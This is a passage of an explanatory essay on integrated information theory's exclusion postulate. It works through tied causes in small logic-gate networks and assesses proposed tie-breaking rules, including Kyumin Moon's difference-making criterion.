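# The exclusion postulate of integrated information theory and the problem of underdetermined qualia

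## What does integrated information theory claim, and what must it exclude?

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. Its central claim is that an experience is identical to a certain structure of causes and effects within a physical system. Someone who knew exactly how the system worked could therefore calculate, in principle, whether it is conscious, to what degree, and what its experience is like. For some systems, however, the calculation gives several equally good answers when there should be only one. In *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia* (*Entropy*, April 2019), Kyumin Moon, a philosopher at Seoul National University, traced this problem to a single component of the theory, the exclusion postulate.

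Moon worked with version 3.0 of IIT, which *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) set out. It has since been replaced by version 4.0, presented in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023). Version 4.0 keeps exclusion as an axiom, but Moon's argument depends on the details of 3.0.

### From experience to physics

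Neuroscientists who study consciousness usually begin with the brain and ask which kinds of activity accompany experience. Tononi goes in the opposite direction. He begins with properties that he takes every experience to have, which he calls axioms, and infers for each a property that a physical system must have in order to account for it. These inferred properties are the postulates. Version 3.0 has five axioms:

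- Existence: consciousness exists, and whoever has it cannot doubt that it does.
- Composition: each experience has structure, for instance a red triangle on the left and a blue square on the right.
- Information: each experience is the particular one it is, and so differs from an immense number of others.
- Integration: each experience is a whole. Seeing the word "BECAUSE" is not seeing "BE" and, separately, seeing "CAUSE".
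- Exclusion: each experience is definite. It has the content and borders it has, and is not several experiences superposed.

The exclusion axiom applies to both the content of an experience and the speed at which it flows. Tononi (2015), in *Integrated information theory*, gives the example of seeing a bedroom with a blue book in it. Under the axiom, a person having this experience does not also have a poorer one that lacks the distinction between coloured and uncoloured, or a richer one in which high blood pressure feels different from low. Each moment of the experience takes in perhaps a hundred milliseconds, and the person has no second experience whose moments last a few milliseconds or several hours.

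Exclusion is the least secure of the axioms. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in a largely sympathetic review also titled *Integrated information theory*, call it reasonable but arguably the only axiom that is not obvious from introspection. A person can notice that an experience is unified, but if a poorer experience existed alongside the full one, the person having the full one could not notice it.

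The postulates restate the axioms in terms of cause and effect. For a system to exist in its own right, its units must make a difference to one another (existence), alone and in combination (composition). They must do so in a specific way (information) that does not reduce to what separate parts do (integration). Where several irreducible candidates compete, only the most irreducible one counts (exclusion). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* treats the steps from axioms to postulates as inferences to the best explanation, not deductions, and notes that they can be resisted. For example, epiphenomenalists accept that experience exists but deny that it has any effects, so they can accept the existence axiom and reject the postulate. Moon finds the step from axiom to postulate natural for information and integration but obscure for exclusion,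 and offers an argument to fill the gap.

### Causes, effects and small phi

IIT 3.0 applies to systems of discrete units, such as logic gates or idealised neurons, that update their states in steps. Oizumi and colleagues illustrate it with a network of three logic gates, each of which takes its inputs from the other two. Mayner, Marshall and colleagues (2017), in *PyPhi*, use the same network to demonstrate their software for calculating the theory's quantities. Gate A is an OR gate, which turns on if at least one of its inputs was on. Gate B is an AND gate, which turns on only if both were. Gate C is an XOR gate, which turns on if exactly one was. At the moment under study, A is on and B and C are off.

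The analysis starts from a table of transition probabilities. The investigator puts the network into each of its eight possible states, lets it run for one step, and records what follows. Every state gets equal weight, even if it would rarely occur in the undisturbed network, because the aim is to learn how the units affect one another, not which states are common.

A *mechanism* is any unit or group of units in its current state. A *purview* is a set of units whose previous or next state we consider in relation to that mechanism. For example, the mechanism could be gate C, which is now off, and the purview could be A and B at the previous step. C is an XOR gate with inputs A and B, so it is off only if they agreed. A and B were therefore either both off or both on, with a probability of 1/2 each, and the two mixed combinations have a probability of zero. This distribution is the *cause repertoire*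 of C over A and B. An *effect repertoire* is the same kind of distribution over the next state of a purview.

The quantity φ ("small phi") measures how far such a repertoire depends on the mechanism and purview holding together. To calculate it, one cuts connections between them by replacing their signals with random noise, then compares the repertoire before and after. Cutting C off from A, from B or from both makes all four combinations equally likely. The earth mover's distance measures the difference as the least work needed to turn one repertoire into the other by moving probability between states. A move takes more work the more units differ between the two states. Here a quarter of the probability has to move from "both off" to one of the mixed states, and another quarter from "both on" to the other mixed state. Each move changes a single unit, so the distance is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

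Some cuts usually do more damage than others, and φ is the damage done by the least damaging one. If any cut makes no difference, φ is zero and the system is only a collection of parts, not a whole.

The value also depends on the purview. Learning that C is off reveals nothing about the previous state of A alone, which is as likely to have been on as off, or of B alone. It also reveals nothing about C's own previous state, since C does not feed into itself. Six of the network's seven purviews therefore give this mechanism a φ of zero. The exception is A and B together, so their joint state is the cause of C's being off.

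Here the exclusion postulate makes its first appearance. In the theory's terms, a mechanism has one cause and one effect: those with the highest φ over all candidate purviews. The search for the cause is separate from the search for the effect, and the two can end at different purviews. The irreducibility of the mechanism as a whole is the smaller of the two results:

φ max = min (highest φ among causes, highest φ among effects)

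Oizumi and colleagues take the minimum of the two values because a unit that receives signals from the system but sends none back doesn't affect the system, and a unit that sends signals but receives none isn't affected by it. In either case one value is zero, so the minimum is zero.

The pair of gates B and C, both off, illustrates the whole procedure. Two purviews give this pair an irreducible cause. The previous states of A and B together give φ = 1/3, and the previous states of all three gates give φ = 1/6, so the first is selected. The selected effect purview is the next state of A. Because A is an OR gate, it is certain to be off one step after B and C are both off, but cutting either connection raises its chance of being on to 1/2. This gives φ = 1/2 for the effect. The pair's φ max is the smaller of the cause and effect values, 1/3. The selected cause and effect repertoires together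 are the pair's *maximally irreducible cause-effect repertoire*, or MICE.

### The whole structure and big phi

Three gates can form seven mechanisms: three single gates, three pairs and the full trio. In the state under study, all of them except the pair of A and C have a MICE. With C off, the AND gate B will be off at the next step whether A is on or off, and A and C have no joint effect elsewhere in the network. The six MICEs, each with its φ, make up the network's *cause-effect structure*. Oizumi and colleagues call this a conceptual structure and depict it as a constellation, with one star for each of the six mechanisms.

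The integration postulate applies to this structure too. One divides the units into two parts, replaces the influence of one part on the other with noise, in one direction only, and recalculates the cause-effect structure. Φ ("big phi") is the distance between the original structure and the recalculated one, again for the cut that changes the structure least. In the three-gate network, that cut removes the influence of A and B on C. It eliminates four of the six MICEs, and Φ is 1.92. Because each cut removes influence in only one direction, a set of units has a Φ of zero whenever some part of it only sends signals to the rest or only receives them.

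Exclusion also applies at the level of the system. Many overlapping sets of units can have a Φ above zero, but only the one with the highest value is a *complex*, and according to IIT it alone is conscious. In the example, the complex is the full trio A, B and C. Oizumi and colleagues also embed the trio in a larger network, where it forms an integrated set of five with two more units, D and E. The trio has a higher Φ than the five, so the five are not a complex. D and E do not overlap with the trio and form a small complex of their own.

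According to the identity thesis, the cause-effect structure of a complex is identical to the experience. The structure's shape is the quality of the experience, and its Φ is the amount of consciousness. Nobody has calculated the structure or its Φ for a brain. Oizumi and colleagues put the practical limit at about a dozen units, and Barrett and colleagues say the quantities are not well defined for real physical systems, whose next state often depends on earlier states as well as the present one.

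### Two senses of "quale"

Philosophers use the word *quale* (plural *qualia*) for the felt quality of an experience, such as the redness of red or the sting of a burn. IIT 3.0 uses it in two technical senses. A quale in the narrow sense is a single MICE, which is what one mechanism contributes to the experience. A quale in the broad sense is the entire cause-effect structure of a complex, and so the whole experience.

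A MICE corresponds only loosely to what philosophers mean by a quale, though Moon describes the two as similar, perhaps even identical. Oizumi and colleagues describe a light detector of two units, each with a MICE that concerns only the other unit. A blue-light detector and a temperature sensor with the same internal wiring would have exactly the same structure, and so the same bare experience, without any blueness or warmth. On their account, a MICE gets its meaning from its place among all the others, and something like blueness would need a great many of them. This fits better with *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026), in which narrow qualia correspond to substructures within the whole. Still, if the theory leaves one MICE undetermined, it also leaves undetermined the structure that contains it, and therefore the experience.

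### Why the theory needs exclusion twice

At the level of mechanisms, exclusion gives an experience definite content. The pair of B and C has two irreducible causes, which are different probability distributions with φ values of 1/3 and 1/6. If both counted, the pair would contribute two overlapping contents at once, and that part of the experience would not be definite. Oizumi and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that has a few strong synapses and many weak ones. One could say that the strong synapses caused it to fire, or the strong ones and some of the weak ones, or all of them plus stray receptors and cosmic rays, and so on. They invoke a causal version of Occam's razor, the principle that causes should not be multiplied beyond necessity. If only one cause can count, they argue, it should be the one whose loss would make the most difference, because in IIT to exist is to make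 a difference. Tononi adds that allowing overlapping causes would count the same difference several times.

This restriction applies only among the candidate causes, or candidate effects, of a single mechanism. Gate B alone and the pair of B and C can both contribute to the experience, because they are different mechanisms with different roles, and the composition axiom requires this kind of layering.

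At the level of systems, exclusion sets the boundary of an experience. A human brain contains many overlapping sets of neurons with some degree of integration, including the main network, the same network without one neuron, and the same network with a few more. Without a rule for choosing among them, each set would have its own experience. The rule also applies to groups of people. People in conversation influence one another, so the group may have a Φ above zero, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the links between people are far weaker than those inside each head. Under this rule, the individuals are therefore conscious and the group is not.

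In 2019, the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch pointed out a problem with this border. Whether a set of units is conscious depends partly on what lies outside it, because a larger set with a higher Φ would displace it. This seems to conflict with the idea that experience exists for itself, independently of anything external. Barrett and colleagues reply that the axiom requires only that experience not depend on an outside observer's point of view, and that outside matter may still have an influence. Their reply removes the contradiction, but it leaves the odd result that new connections to neighbouring units could end one experience and replace it with another.

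Both selections pick the candidate with the largest value, so they give a unique result only if no candidates tie for it. There is no tie for the pair of B and C, but Krohn and Ostwald found in *Computing Integrated Information* (2016) that for some other mechanisms in the same three-gate network, several candidates tie for the largest value.

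## How can the theory fail to say which experience a system has?

In the three-gate network, one of the ties concerns the simplest kind of mechanism, a single gate (A). Krohn and Ostwald found it while rewriting the theory's calculations using ordinary probability distributions. Their φ values matched the published ones for all six MICEs, but some of their cause and effect repertoires did not. In those cases, several repertoires shared the highest φ, and the exclusion postulate gave no basis for choosing among them. Krohn and Ostwald called this problem *quale underdetermination*.

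### Three equally good causes

Gate A is an OR gate with inputs from B and C. It is on, so at least one of B and C was on at the previous step. The three possible combinations (only B on, only C on, both on) each have a probability of 1/3. B was on in two of them, so the probability that B was on is 2/3, and the same is true of C.

To find the cause, one calculates φ for each purview using the earth mover's distance, in which each move counts as the probability moved times the number of units that change.

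- B alone: B was on with probability 2/3 and off with probability 1/3. There is only one connection to cut, and without it both probabilities are 1/2. A probability of 1/6 has to move, and one unit changes, so φ = 1/6.
- C alone: the calculation is the same, and φ = 1/6.
- B and C together: "both off" has a probability of zero, and the other three combinations have 1/3 each. Cutting A off from both inputs makes all four equally likely, at a cost of 1/3. Cutting A off from C alone does less damage. B is still on with probability 2/3, but C is now as likely to be on as off, so "both off" and "only C on" have a probability of 1/6 each. The cut has moved 1/6 from "only C on" to "both off", which differ in one unit. Cutting A off from B alone costs the same, so φ = 1/6.

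The other four purviews include the previous state of A. A has no connection to itself, so cutting that part away loses nothing, and φ is zero. Three candidates therefore tie for the highest φ.

| Candidate cause | What A's being on implies | φ | Distance from uniform | φ × distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | B was on with probability 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/36 |
| C | C was on with probability 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/36 |
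| B and C | B and C were not both off | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/18 |

### What depends on the choice

The tie matters because IIT 3.0 uses the repertoires as well as the φ values. Oizumi and colleagues place each MICE in a space with one axis for every possible past state of the system and one for every possible future state, which makes sixteen axes for three gates. The probabilities in the two repertoires are the MICE's coordinates. If the cause of A is B alone, the four past states in which B was on have a probability of 1/6 each and the other four have 1/12. If the cause is B and C together, six past states have a probability of 1/6 each and two have zero. These are different points, so the two causes give structures with different shapes and experiences with different qualities.

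The tie also affects *conceptual information*. To calculate it, one measures how far each MICE's cause and effect repertoires lie from what they would be if the mechanism's state were unknown, which for causes is the uniform distribution. One then adds the two distances, multiplies by the φ of the MICE, and sums the results over the whole structure. The φ of A's MICE is 1/6, the φ of its cause, because its effect has a higher φ. As the table shows, the cause contributes either 1/36 or 1/18, depending on how the tie is broken.

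Choosing between B alone and C alone would change what the experience is like without changing conceptual information. The two repertoires are 1/3 apart, because turning one into the other means moving a probability of 1/6 from "only B on" to "only C on", which changes the state of two units.

The effect on Φ is less direct, because the least damaging cut in this network leaves the MICEs of A and B intact. If A's tie is resolved the same way before and after the cut, A adds nothing to Φ. But gate C has a tie among its effects. C is off, which lowers the chance that A will be on at the next step from 3/4 to 1/2, and the chance that B will be on from 1/4 to zero. The next state of A, the next state of B and the two together all have a φ of 1/4. The published Φ of 1.92 is based on the two together, whose distance from the baseline is 1/2. With either gate alone, the distance would be 1/4 and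 the contribution of C's MICE would be smaller by 1/16, so Φ could be no higher than about 1.85.

Gate B, an AND gate that is off, is the mirror image of A and also has a tie. Its candidate causes are A alone, C alone, and A and C together. With three options for each gate, the network has at least 27 possible cause-effect structures, although under IIT it has one experience. Ties can also affect which units are conscious, since choosing a different tied option within one set of units could change which of several overlapping sets has the highest Φ.

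Hanson and Walker (2023), in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, measured how much Φ varies with such choices. They extended the PyPhi software to follow every tied option to the end of the calculation, and applied it to ten small systems from the literature. Only one system, a pair of units that copy each other's state, had a single value of Φ. For a three-unit part of a model of the yeast cell cycle, they found 244 values between 0 and 0.83, compared with a published value of 0.09. In three of the ten systems, the possible values included both zero and positive numbers, so IIT 3.0 does not determine whether those systems are conscious.

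One of the three is a network of two gates, an AND and an OR, each with inputs from itself and the other. When both gates are off, a gate's connection to itself ties with its connection to the other gate. If each gate's own previous state is chosen as its cause and its own next state as its effect, cutting the gates apart leaves both MICEs intact, and Φ is zero. If the other gate is chosen as cause and effect instead, the same cut damages them. Hanson and Walker count 83 Φ values for this network. Their total is somewhat generous, because it includes cases in which the same tie is broken one way before the cut and another way after it, but the zero does not depend on such cases.

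Hanson and Walker also argue that ties must become more common as systems grow, because the number of purviews grows faster than the number of values φ can take, but their counting does not support this. They put the number of ways to distribute *n* equal portions of probability over *n* states at no more than *n*², but for four states there are 35 ways, not 16. They put the number of purviews at *n*!, or 24 in this case, but a system with four states has two units and only three purviews. How often ties occur in large systems remains an open question. In small systems, ties result from symmetry. An OR gate's two inputs affect its output in the same way, so any measure of their influence will give them equal values.

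### The largest purview

IIT already had a rule for ties, which Oizumi and colleagues state in the caption of a supplementary figure. When purviews have identical φ values, the largest one is the cause, because it carries information about more units for the same irreducibility. In the example, the cause of A being on is therefore B and C together.

There is a good case for this answer. A's being on rules out only the possibility that B and C were both off, and only the joint repertoire contains this fact. One can also recover the other two repertoires from the joint one by ignoring C or B, but not the reverse.

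But this tie-breaking rule does not follow from exclusion. According to the same caption, a neuron's cause is the set that a cut affects most, not the most comprehensive set of possible causes. Comprehensiveness is used only to break ties. Hanson and Walker object that the postulates give no reason for this, and that other rules would fit the axioms equally well.

The rule also fails when the largest candidates are the same size. Tononi had recognized this two years before IIT 3.0. Moon quotes a footnote to *Integrated information theory of consciousness: an updated account* (2012) in which Tononi proposed the same rule and wrote that, when tied candidates have equal scope, "only one is realized as a concept, although which one is indeterminate".

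This keeps the experience definite, as the exclusion axiom requires, but it creates a serious problem. If nothing about a system's wiring or state determines which cause is realised, two identical systems in identical states could have different experiences. The theory's central aim was to let us calculate an experience from complete knowledge of the physical system, and that would be impossible even in principle.

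Ties between purviews of equal size are easy to construct. The systems in Hanson and Walker's survey consist mostly of gates with two inputs, where the usual tie is between one input, the other input and both, so the largest purview is unique. They therefore also tested three majority gates, each of which takes inputs from all three gates and turns on if at least two of them were on. When all three are off, any two of them as a mechanism have three tied causes, each consisting of two gates. The gates are interchangeable, so neither φ nor size can separate the candidates, and the network still has a range of Φ values under the rule of choosing the largest purview. PyPhi gets a single value by taking whichever candidate comes first in its list, but the order of the list is unrelated to the system's experience.

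### The smallest purview

Krohn and Ostwald propose the opposite rule, which selects the smaller of two equally irreducible purviews. They base it on the same principle of parsimony that Oizumi and colleagues used to justify exclusion. If B alone is as irreducible as B and C together, they argue, naming both multiplies causes without need.

The argument depends on counting B and C together as two causes, but in IIT 3.0 they are one cause. Oizumi and colleagues define a single cause as a probability distribution over the past states of one set of inputs, however many units the set contains. The principle of parsimony forbids a mechanism from having two such distributions at once, but it does not make a distribution over one unit better than a distribution over two. Hanson and Walker similarly argue that the principle was meant to justify exclusion, not to determine the size of a purview.

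Even if one accepts the rule, it does not resolve the example. It eliminates the combination of B and C but leaves a tie between B alone and C alone, which differ in quality but contribute equally to conceptual information.

Krohn and Ostwald therefore add a second rule, which is to choose the remaining candidate that most shapes the rest of the structure. One way to measure this is to count how many of the untied causes each unit belongs to. Gate C on its own has the previous states of A and B as its cause, and so does the pair of B and C. Both causes include B, which gives it the highest count among the candidates, so B alone is the cause of A's being on.

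They connect this rule with experience, in which a blaring sound or a glaring colour can shape the whole more than other things the person perceives. The comparison is suggestive, but it does not explain why a unit that matters to *other* mechanisms should be the cause of this one. B and C have the same influence on A. Under the rule, rewiring a different part of the network could change what caused A to be on, even if A and its inputs stayed the same.

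Krohn and Ostwald acknowledge that their second rule may not always produce a winner. It fails for the three majority gates, for example, because all three have the same role and counting roles cannot distinguish them.

### Making Φ independent of the choice

Krohn and Ostwald also suggest a change that would protect Φ without resolving the ties. The tied repertoires differ, but their φ values are by definition the same. They therefore define Φ from the φ values alone, as the total for the intact system minus the total after the least damaging cut:

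Φ = (sum of φ max before the cut) − (sum of φ max after the cut)

In the three-gate network, the φ max values are 1/6 for A, 1/6 for B, 1/4 for C, 1/4 for the pair of A and B, 1/3 for the pair of B and C, and 1/2 for all three, which add up to 5/3. After the cut, only A and B keep their MICEs, with a total of 1/3, so Φ is 5/3 − 1/3 = 4/3, or about 1.333. This is lower than the published 1.92 because the new formula leaves out the distances, so the lower value does not mean that the network is less integrated.

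They justify the change by arguing that the amount of consciousness should depend on how much a system integrates, not on what it integrates. They point out that Oizumi and colleagues themselves separate the two, citing meditative states in which a person is highly aware but experiences very little content. In IIT 3.0, by contrast, Φ depends on where each MICE lies in the space, and therefore on the quality of the experience.

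Hanson and Walker reply that this discards the shapes of the probability distributions, and with them the theory's whole notion of qualia. That overstates the loss, because the distributions still exist and can still describe the quality of an experience, even if they are no longer used to calculate its amount.

The two-gate network of an AND and an OR poses a more serious difficulty. Hanson and Walker report that Krohn and Ostwald's Φ is zero there, although each gate influences the other. This happens because of the tie. When one cuts the connection between the gates, each gate still has its connection to itself, which has the same φ, so the total does not change. The new definition therefore gives a unique answer for this network, namely that it is not conscious. Krohn and Ostwald also note that in rare cases a cut creates a new MICE, so the total could rise and Φ could be negative.

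Even where the formula works well, it determines only the amount of consciousness. The three-gate network has at least 27 candidate structures, all with the same φ values and therefore the same Φ of 1.333. Each structure would be a different experience, and the formula does not determine which one the network has.

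## How does Kyumin Moon argue that tied causes must all be excluded?

The exclusion postulate forbids the simplest response to a tie, which is to let every tied cause count. Gate A, for example, cannot contribute all three of its causes to the experience. Moon first asks what justifies the postulate, and then what should happen when causes tie.

### From one experience to one cause

Moon thinks the information postulate follows naturally from its axiom. If experience is informative, the mechanisms behind it must produce information, because otherwise nothing would explain why it is informative. The exclusion postulate follows less clearly from its axiom, because it seems that an experience could be definite even if a mechanism behind it had several causes.

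Oizumi and colleagues bridge this gap with Occam's razor, but Moon objects that the razor supports only half of what they need. The postulate combines two claims: that a mechanism contributes a single cause-effect repertoire, and that this repertoire is the most irreducible one. Moon accepts their reasoning for the second claim, which is that a sole cause should be the one that makes the most difference. But Occam's razor requires only that there be no more causes than necessary, and two might be necessary. Moon therefore offers his own argument:

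1. Every experience is exclusive (the exclusion axiom).
2. A mechanism with several irreducible cause-effect repertoires would contribute them either to one experience or to several.
3. If it contributed them to one experience, that experience would not be exclusive.
4. If it contributed them to several experiences, those experiences would not be exclusive.
5. A mechanism therefore contributes only one repertoire.
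6. This repertoire must be the most irreducible one.
7. A mechanism therefore contributes only its MICE (the exclusion postulate).

Moon presents this as a plausible inference and not as a proof. Most of the weight falls on steps 3 and 4.

For step 3, he imagines a mechanism that contributes two repertoires to the visual experience of a woman called Mary. One produces red and the other blue. Because both come from one mechanism, they affect the same part of her visual field, so she sees red and blue in the same place at once. Her experience is partly superposed, which the axiom rules out.

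One could object that the two repertoires might jointly produce a single quale, such as purple. Moon replies that they would first have to merge, and that in IIT information can merge only through integration. Integration takes place among different mechanisms, so one mechanism cannot integrate its own two repertoires.

For step 4, Moon supposes that the left half of Mary's visual field is red, the right half is blue, and one mechanism contributes to both. He argues that the two halves would overlap because they share a physical basis. He compares this to a group of neurons that serves both vision and hearing, which he would expect to produce synaesthesia, such as seeing sounds or hearing colours.

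### Do the steps hold?

Step 3 assumes that everything a mechanism contributes ends up in the same part of the experience. IIT 3.0 does not obviously work this way. The position of a MICE in the cause-effect structure depends on its repertoires, not on which mechanism has them. Two different repertoires would therefore occupy two points, just as the MICEs of two different mechanisms do. The composition axiom allows red and blue within one experience, so they conflict only if they appear in the same place, and Moon needs a further argument to show that they do.

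His reply to the purple objection also seems too strong. Every MICE combines two repertoires of a single mechanism, one for its cause and one for its effect, and IIT 3.0 counts the combination as one quale without requiring a second mechanism to integrate them. Integration among mechanisms is therefore not the only way to get one quale from two repertoires, though this does not show that two *causes* could combine in the same way.

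Step 4 is a problem because IIT lets different mechanisms share units. Gate B contributes to the experience on its own, as part of the pair of B and C, and as part of the full trio, and these contributions do not blend. In Moon's case, the two halves of the visual field share an entire mechanism, but he does not explain why this should make them overlap when sharing only some units does not. Synaesthesia is not a clear example of the problem either, because a person who sees blue on hearing a certain note has an unusual combination of contents, but the experience may still be definite.

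The two halves of a visual field are also parts of one experience, so they are not an example of a mechanism that contributes to several experiences. In IIT, separate experiences belong to separate complexes, and complexes cannot overlap. Moon's conclusion would follow from this, but the argument would then assume exclusion for whole systems, which needs its own justification.

Step 6 depends on the claim that the other causes add nothing to the most irreducible one. The pair of B and C in the three-gate network casts doubt on this, because one of its excluded causes contains information that the selected cause lacks. The selected cause, the previous state of A and B, establishes that A and B agreed but leaves C's previous state open. Only the less irreducible cause, the previous state of all three gates, rules out that all three were on, since the AND gate B would then be on now.

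Moon's argument makes it less attractive to let every tied cause count, especially for someone who thinks each mechanism corresponds to one spot in the experience, but it does not rule the option out.

### Is the exclusion axiom secure?

The argument also depends on its first premise, the axiom itself. In 2018 the philosopher Tim Bayne argued in *On the axiomatic foundations of the integrated information theory of consciousness* that none of IIT's five axioms can do the job the theory gives it, which requires an axiom to be self-evident, true of every possible experience, and substantive enough to constrain a theory of consciousness.

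Bayne considers a weak and a strong reading of exclusion. On the weak reading, some contents are definitely present in an experience and others are definitely absent. This is hard to deny, but every theory of consciousness agrees with it. On the strong reading, the contents of experience are never vague, which is far from self-evident. Someone who looks at a tiger sees stripes but probably does not experience exactly 78 of them.

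Moon similarly doubts that each moment of experience has a definite duration. IIT's proponents give a range from tens to hundreds of milliseconds, and people are poor judges of such short intervals.

The weak reading is not enough for Moon's argument. If an experience needs only *some* definite contents, one patch of Mary's visual field could be unsettled between red and blue without violating the axiom. But he does not need the strong reading either. An axiom that ruled out superposition but allowed vagueness would be enough, because seeing a tiger with an indefinite number of stripes is different from having two superposed experiences, one of 77 stripes and one of 78. That axiom would still face Barrett and colleagues' objection that introspection cannot confirm it.

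In the Brains Blog's *Symposium on Bayne*, Hedda Hassel Mørch argued that the axioms need only be self-evident on introspection, so it does not matter if some philosophers reject them on theoretical grounds. She added that experiments confirming the postulates could further support the axioms. Bayne answered that people can learn from introspection what their own experience is like, but not what every possible experience, including a cephalopod's, must be like.

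Colin Klein, another philosopher in the symposium, suggested treating the axioms like those of geometry, which define a class of models that may or may not fit the world. On that view, Moon could still derive the postulate from the axiom, but the derivation would give no reason to believe either.

### The difference-making criterion

Even if the derivation succeeds, it does not settle ties. Moon points out that a unique cause must be the most irreducible one, but several causes can tie for most irreducible. The rules based on purview size are meant to select one of the tied causes, whereas Moon looks for a principle that prevents ties from arising.

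Moon's example is a system of four units, A, B, C and D, which are not the gates of the earlier network. The mechanism is A and B in their present state. It has two equally irreducible causes, each with a φ of 3: the previous state of A and B, and the previous state of C and D.

Removing the previous state of A and B would still leave the mechanism with a cause whose φ is 3, namely the previous state of C and D, so nothing would change from the system's own perspective. In IIT, whatever makes no difference to a system does not exist for that system, so the previous state of A and B does not exist for it. The same reasoning applies to the previous state of C and D, since that of A and B could take its place. Moon concludes that neither candidate is a genuine cause.

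This removal is a hypothetical operation within the system that tests whether a past state makes any difference to the mechanism. It differs from the cut that an outside observer makes to calculate φ.

He calls the resulting rule the *difference-making criterion*. When several causes tie for the highest φ, the rule excludes all of them and moves to the next most irreducible cause. If causes tie at that level too, it excludes them as well, and so on until it reaches a level with only one cause. The same procedure applies to effects. Version 4.0 of IIT later adopted a similar rule for ties between whole systems.

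Hanson and Walker call this "perhaps the most principled" of the proposed solutions. It also removes all ambiguity, since the search always yields one cause or none.

Moon leaves two other possibilities open. His examples assume deterministic systems under ideal conditions, and in real systems noise or spontaneous fluctuations might break ties. Alternatively, one could choose the tied cause that results in the highest or lowest Φ, but he does not say which would be right, or why. Choosing by Φ could also produce new ties, because relabelling interchangeable gates turns one candidate structure into another with the same Φ.

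### Two sufficient causes

Moon describes his example as a kind of causal overdetermination, in which an event has two or more sufficient causes. Suppose that two fires, each large enough to destroy a house, reach it at the same moment. If either fire had been absent, the other would still have burned the house down. This doesn't show that the fires played no part, because the house would still be standing if neither had reached it.

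Moon's argument has the same gap. He considers removing each cause while the other stays in place, but never removing both. The previous state of A and B is dispensable only because the previous state of C and D could replace it, and vice versa. If neither past state exists for the system, neither can replace the other, and the reason for excluding them no longer holds.

The criterion also makes φ depend on exact equality. Suppose Moon's mechanism has a third cause with a φ of 1. If the two leading causes both have a φ of 3, the criterion excludes them and the third becomes the mechanism's cause, with a φ of 1. If they have values of 3 and 2.999, the criterion selects the first and counts its full value, although removing it would lower φ by only 0.001.

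Any theory that selects a maximum will produce some abrupt changes, because the content of the experience changes at once when one candidate overtakes another. Under the ordinary rule, the highest φ does not jump, since the two candidates are equal at that moment. Moon's rule excludes both, so the highest φ among the remaining candidates falls from 3 to 1 and then returns to 3 once the tie ends. If noise breaks most ties in real systems, as he suggests, the criterion would rarely apply, but tiny fluctuations could still determine whether it did.

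### When no cause is left

The procedure can replace the tied causes only if there is a next most irreducible cause. Gate A, the OR gate in the three-gate network, has no such cause because every purview outside the tie has a φ of zero. Excluding the tied causes therefore leaves A without a cause, so it has no MICE and drops out of the experience.

Gate B likewise loses all its causes, and gate C loses all its effects. The pair of A and B is also excluded, because its three possible causes (the previous states of A and C, of B and C, and of all three gates) tie with a φ of 1/4, and its other purviews have a φ of zero. Only two of the network's six MICEs remain, those of the pair of B and C and of all three gates together.

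Hanson and Walker applied Moon's criterion to their small systems and found that Φ was zero for several of them, including the network of an AND gate and an OR gate with both gates off. In that network, each gate's only causes are three that tie. The two gates together have no irreducible cause, because the OR gate is off only if both gates were off before, so the AND gate adds no information. The cause-effect structure is therefore empty. Hanson and Walker object that cutting an input to an AND gate affects the gate's ability to integrate information, and that a measure of integrated information should reflect this.

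A defender of the criterion could accept the result, since nobody has independent evidence that two logic gates are conscious. But the gates would then contribute nothing because their inputs are equally effective, even though those inputs do have effects. It is hard to see how this follows from the axiom that experience is definite.

### When tied causes overlap

In Moon's example, the two tied causes have no units in common. In the case of the OR gate, one of the three candidates (B and C together) contains the other two. This changes the outcome of his removal test:

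| Previous state removed | Highest φ that remains for gate A |
|---|---|
| B | 1/6, from C |
| C | 1/6, from B |
| B and C | 0 |

Removing B or C alone makes no difference to φ, but removing both leaves the gate with no cause. Read literally, Moon's own test therefore selects B and C together as the cause. Oizumi and colleagues also choose this joint cause, because it has the largest purview. The test would even ground their choice in the theory's principle that to exist is to make a difference. Moon's rule nevertheless excludes the joint cause, because it ties with B alone and C alone.

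Moon could reply that the test should remove only a repertoire, not the unit states it describes. Deleting the joint repertoire while keeping the repertoires of B and C would leave φ at 1/6. But in his own example he removes the past states of units. Those states affect the mechanism, whereas a repertoire only describes them.

Applying the test instead of the rule would still leave some ties unresolved. In the network of three majority gates, all off, any pair of gates has three tied two-gate causes, each with a φ of 1/6. Removing the previous states of any two gates leaves only the third, which has a lower φ of 0.15, so each of the three candidates makes a difference and the tie remains.

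Moon's rule gives a definite but extreme answer for this network. It leaves the network with no causes at all, although each gate takes inputs from all three. The gates are interchangeable, so every purview of one or two gates ties with the others of the same size, and only the purview of all three gates could be unique. When the mechanism is a single gate, that purview has a φ of 1/4, the same as the other six. When the mechanism is two or three gates, the three-gate purview has a φ of zero, because each gate being off gives the same information about the previous state.

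## How does the current theory handle ties, and what does that mean for judging machines?

Moon wrote about version 3.0 of IIT, and version 4.0 changes the problem he described in three ways. First, a mechanism's cause is now one particular past state instead of a probability distribution over past states. Second, the theory used to find complexes by comparing Φ, which meant working out every candidate's whole cause-effect structure. It now finds them before working out their structures, using a separate quantity, φs ("system phi"), which measures how much less a set of units constrains its own past and future when divided by the weakest cut. Third, Φ is the sum of the φ values of the mechanisms' contributions, now called *distinctions*, and of the relations between distinctions whose causes or effects overlap.

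The third change is that Albantakis and colleagues justify all the theory's selections with one principle, which they call the principle of maximal existence. Under this principle, when several candidates compete to meet a requirement for existence, the one that exists is the one that exists the most, so ties remain possible.

### The OR gate under the new measure

For a single gate such as A, which is on, the new φ of a possible cause is the product of two terms:

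φ = P(cause | A on) × log₂ [ P(A on | cause) / P(A on) ]

The more the cause raises the chance that A is on, the larger the logarithm. The first term reduces the value of a cause that is only one of several possibilities.

The three-gate network of the earlier examples is small enough to work out by hand from the formulas of Albantakis and colleagues, though they do not analyse it themselves. A is an OR gate, so it is on with probability 3/4 if nothing is known about its inputs. If B was on, A is certain to be on. Given that A is on, B was on with probability 2/3, so φ = 2/3 × log₂(4/3), or about 0.28. The same holds for C. For B and C together, three combinations would each have turned A on. Given that A is on, each has probability 1/3, so φ is half as large.

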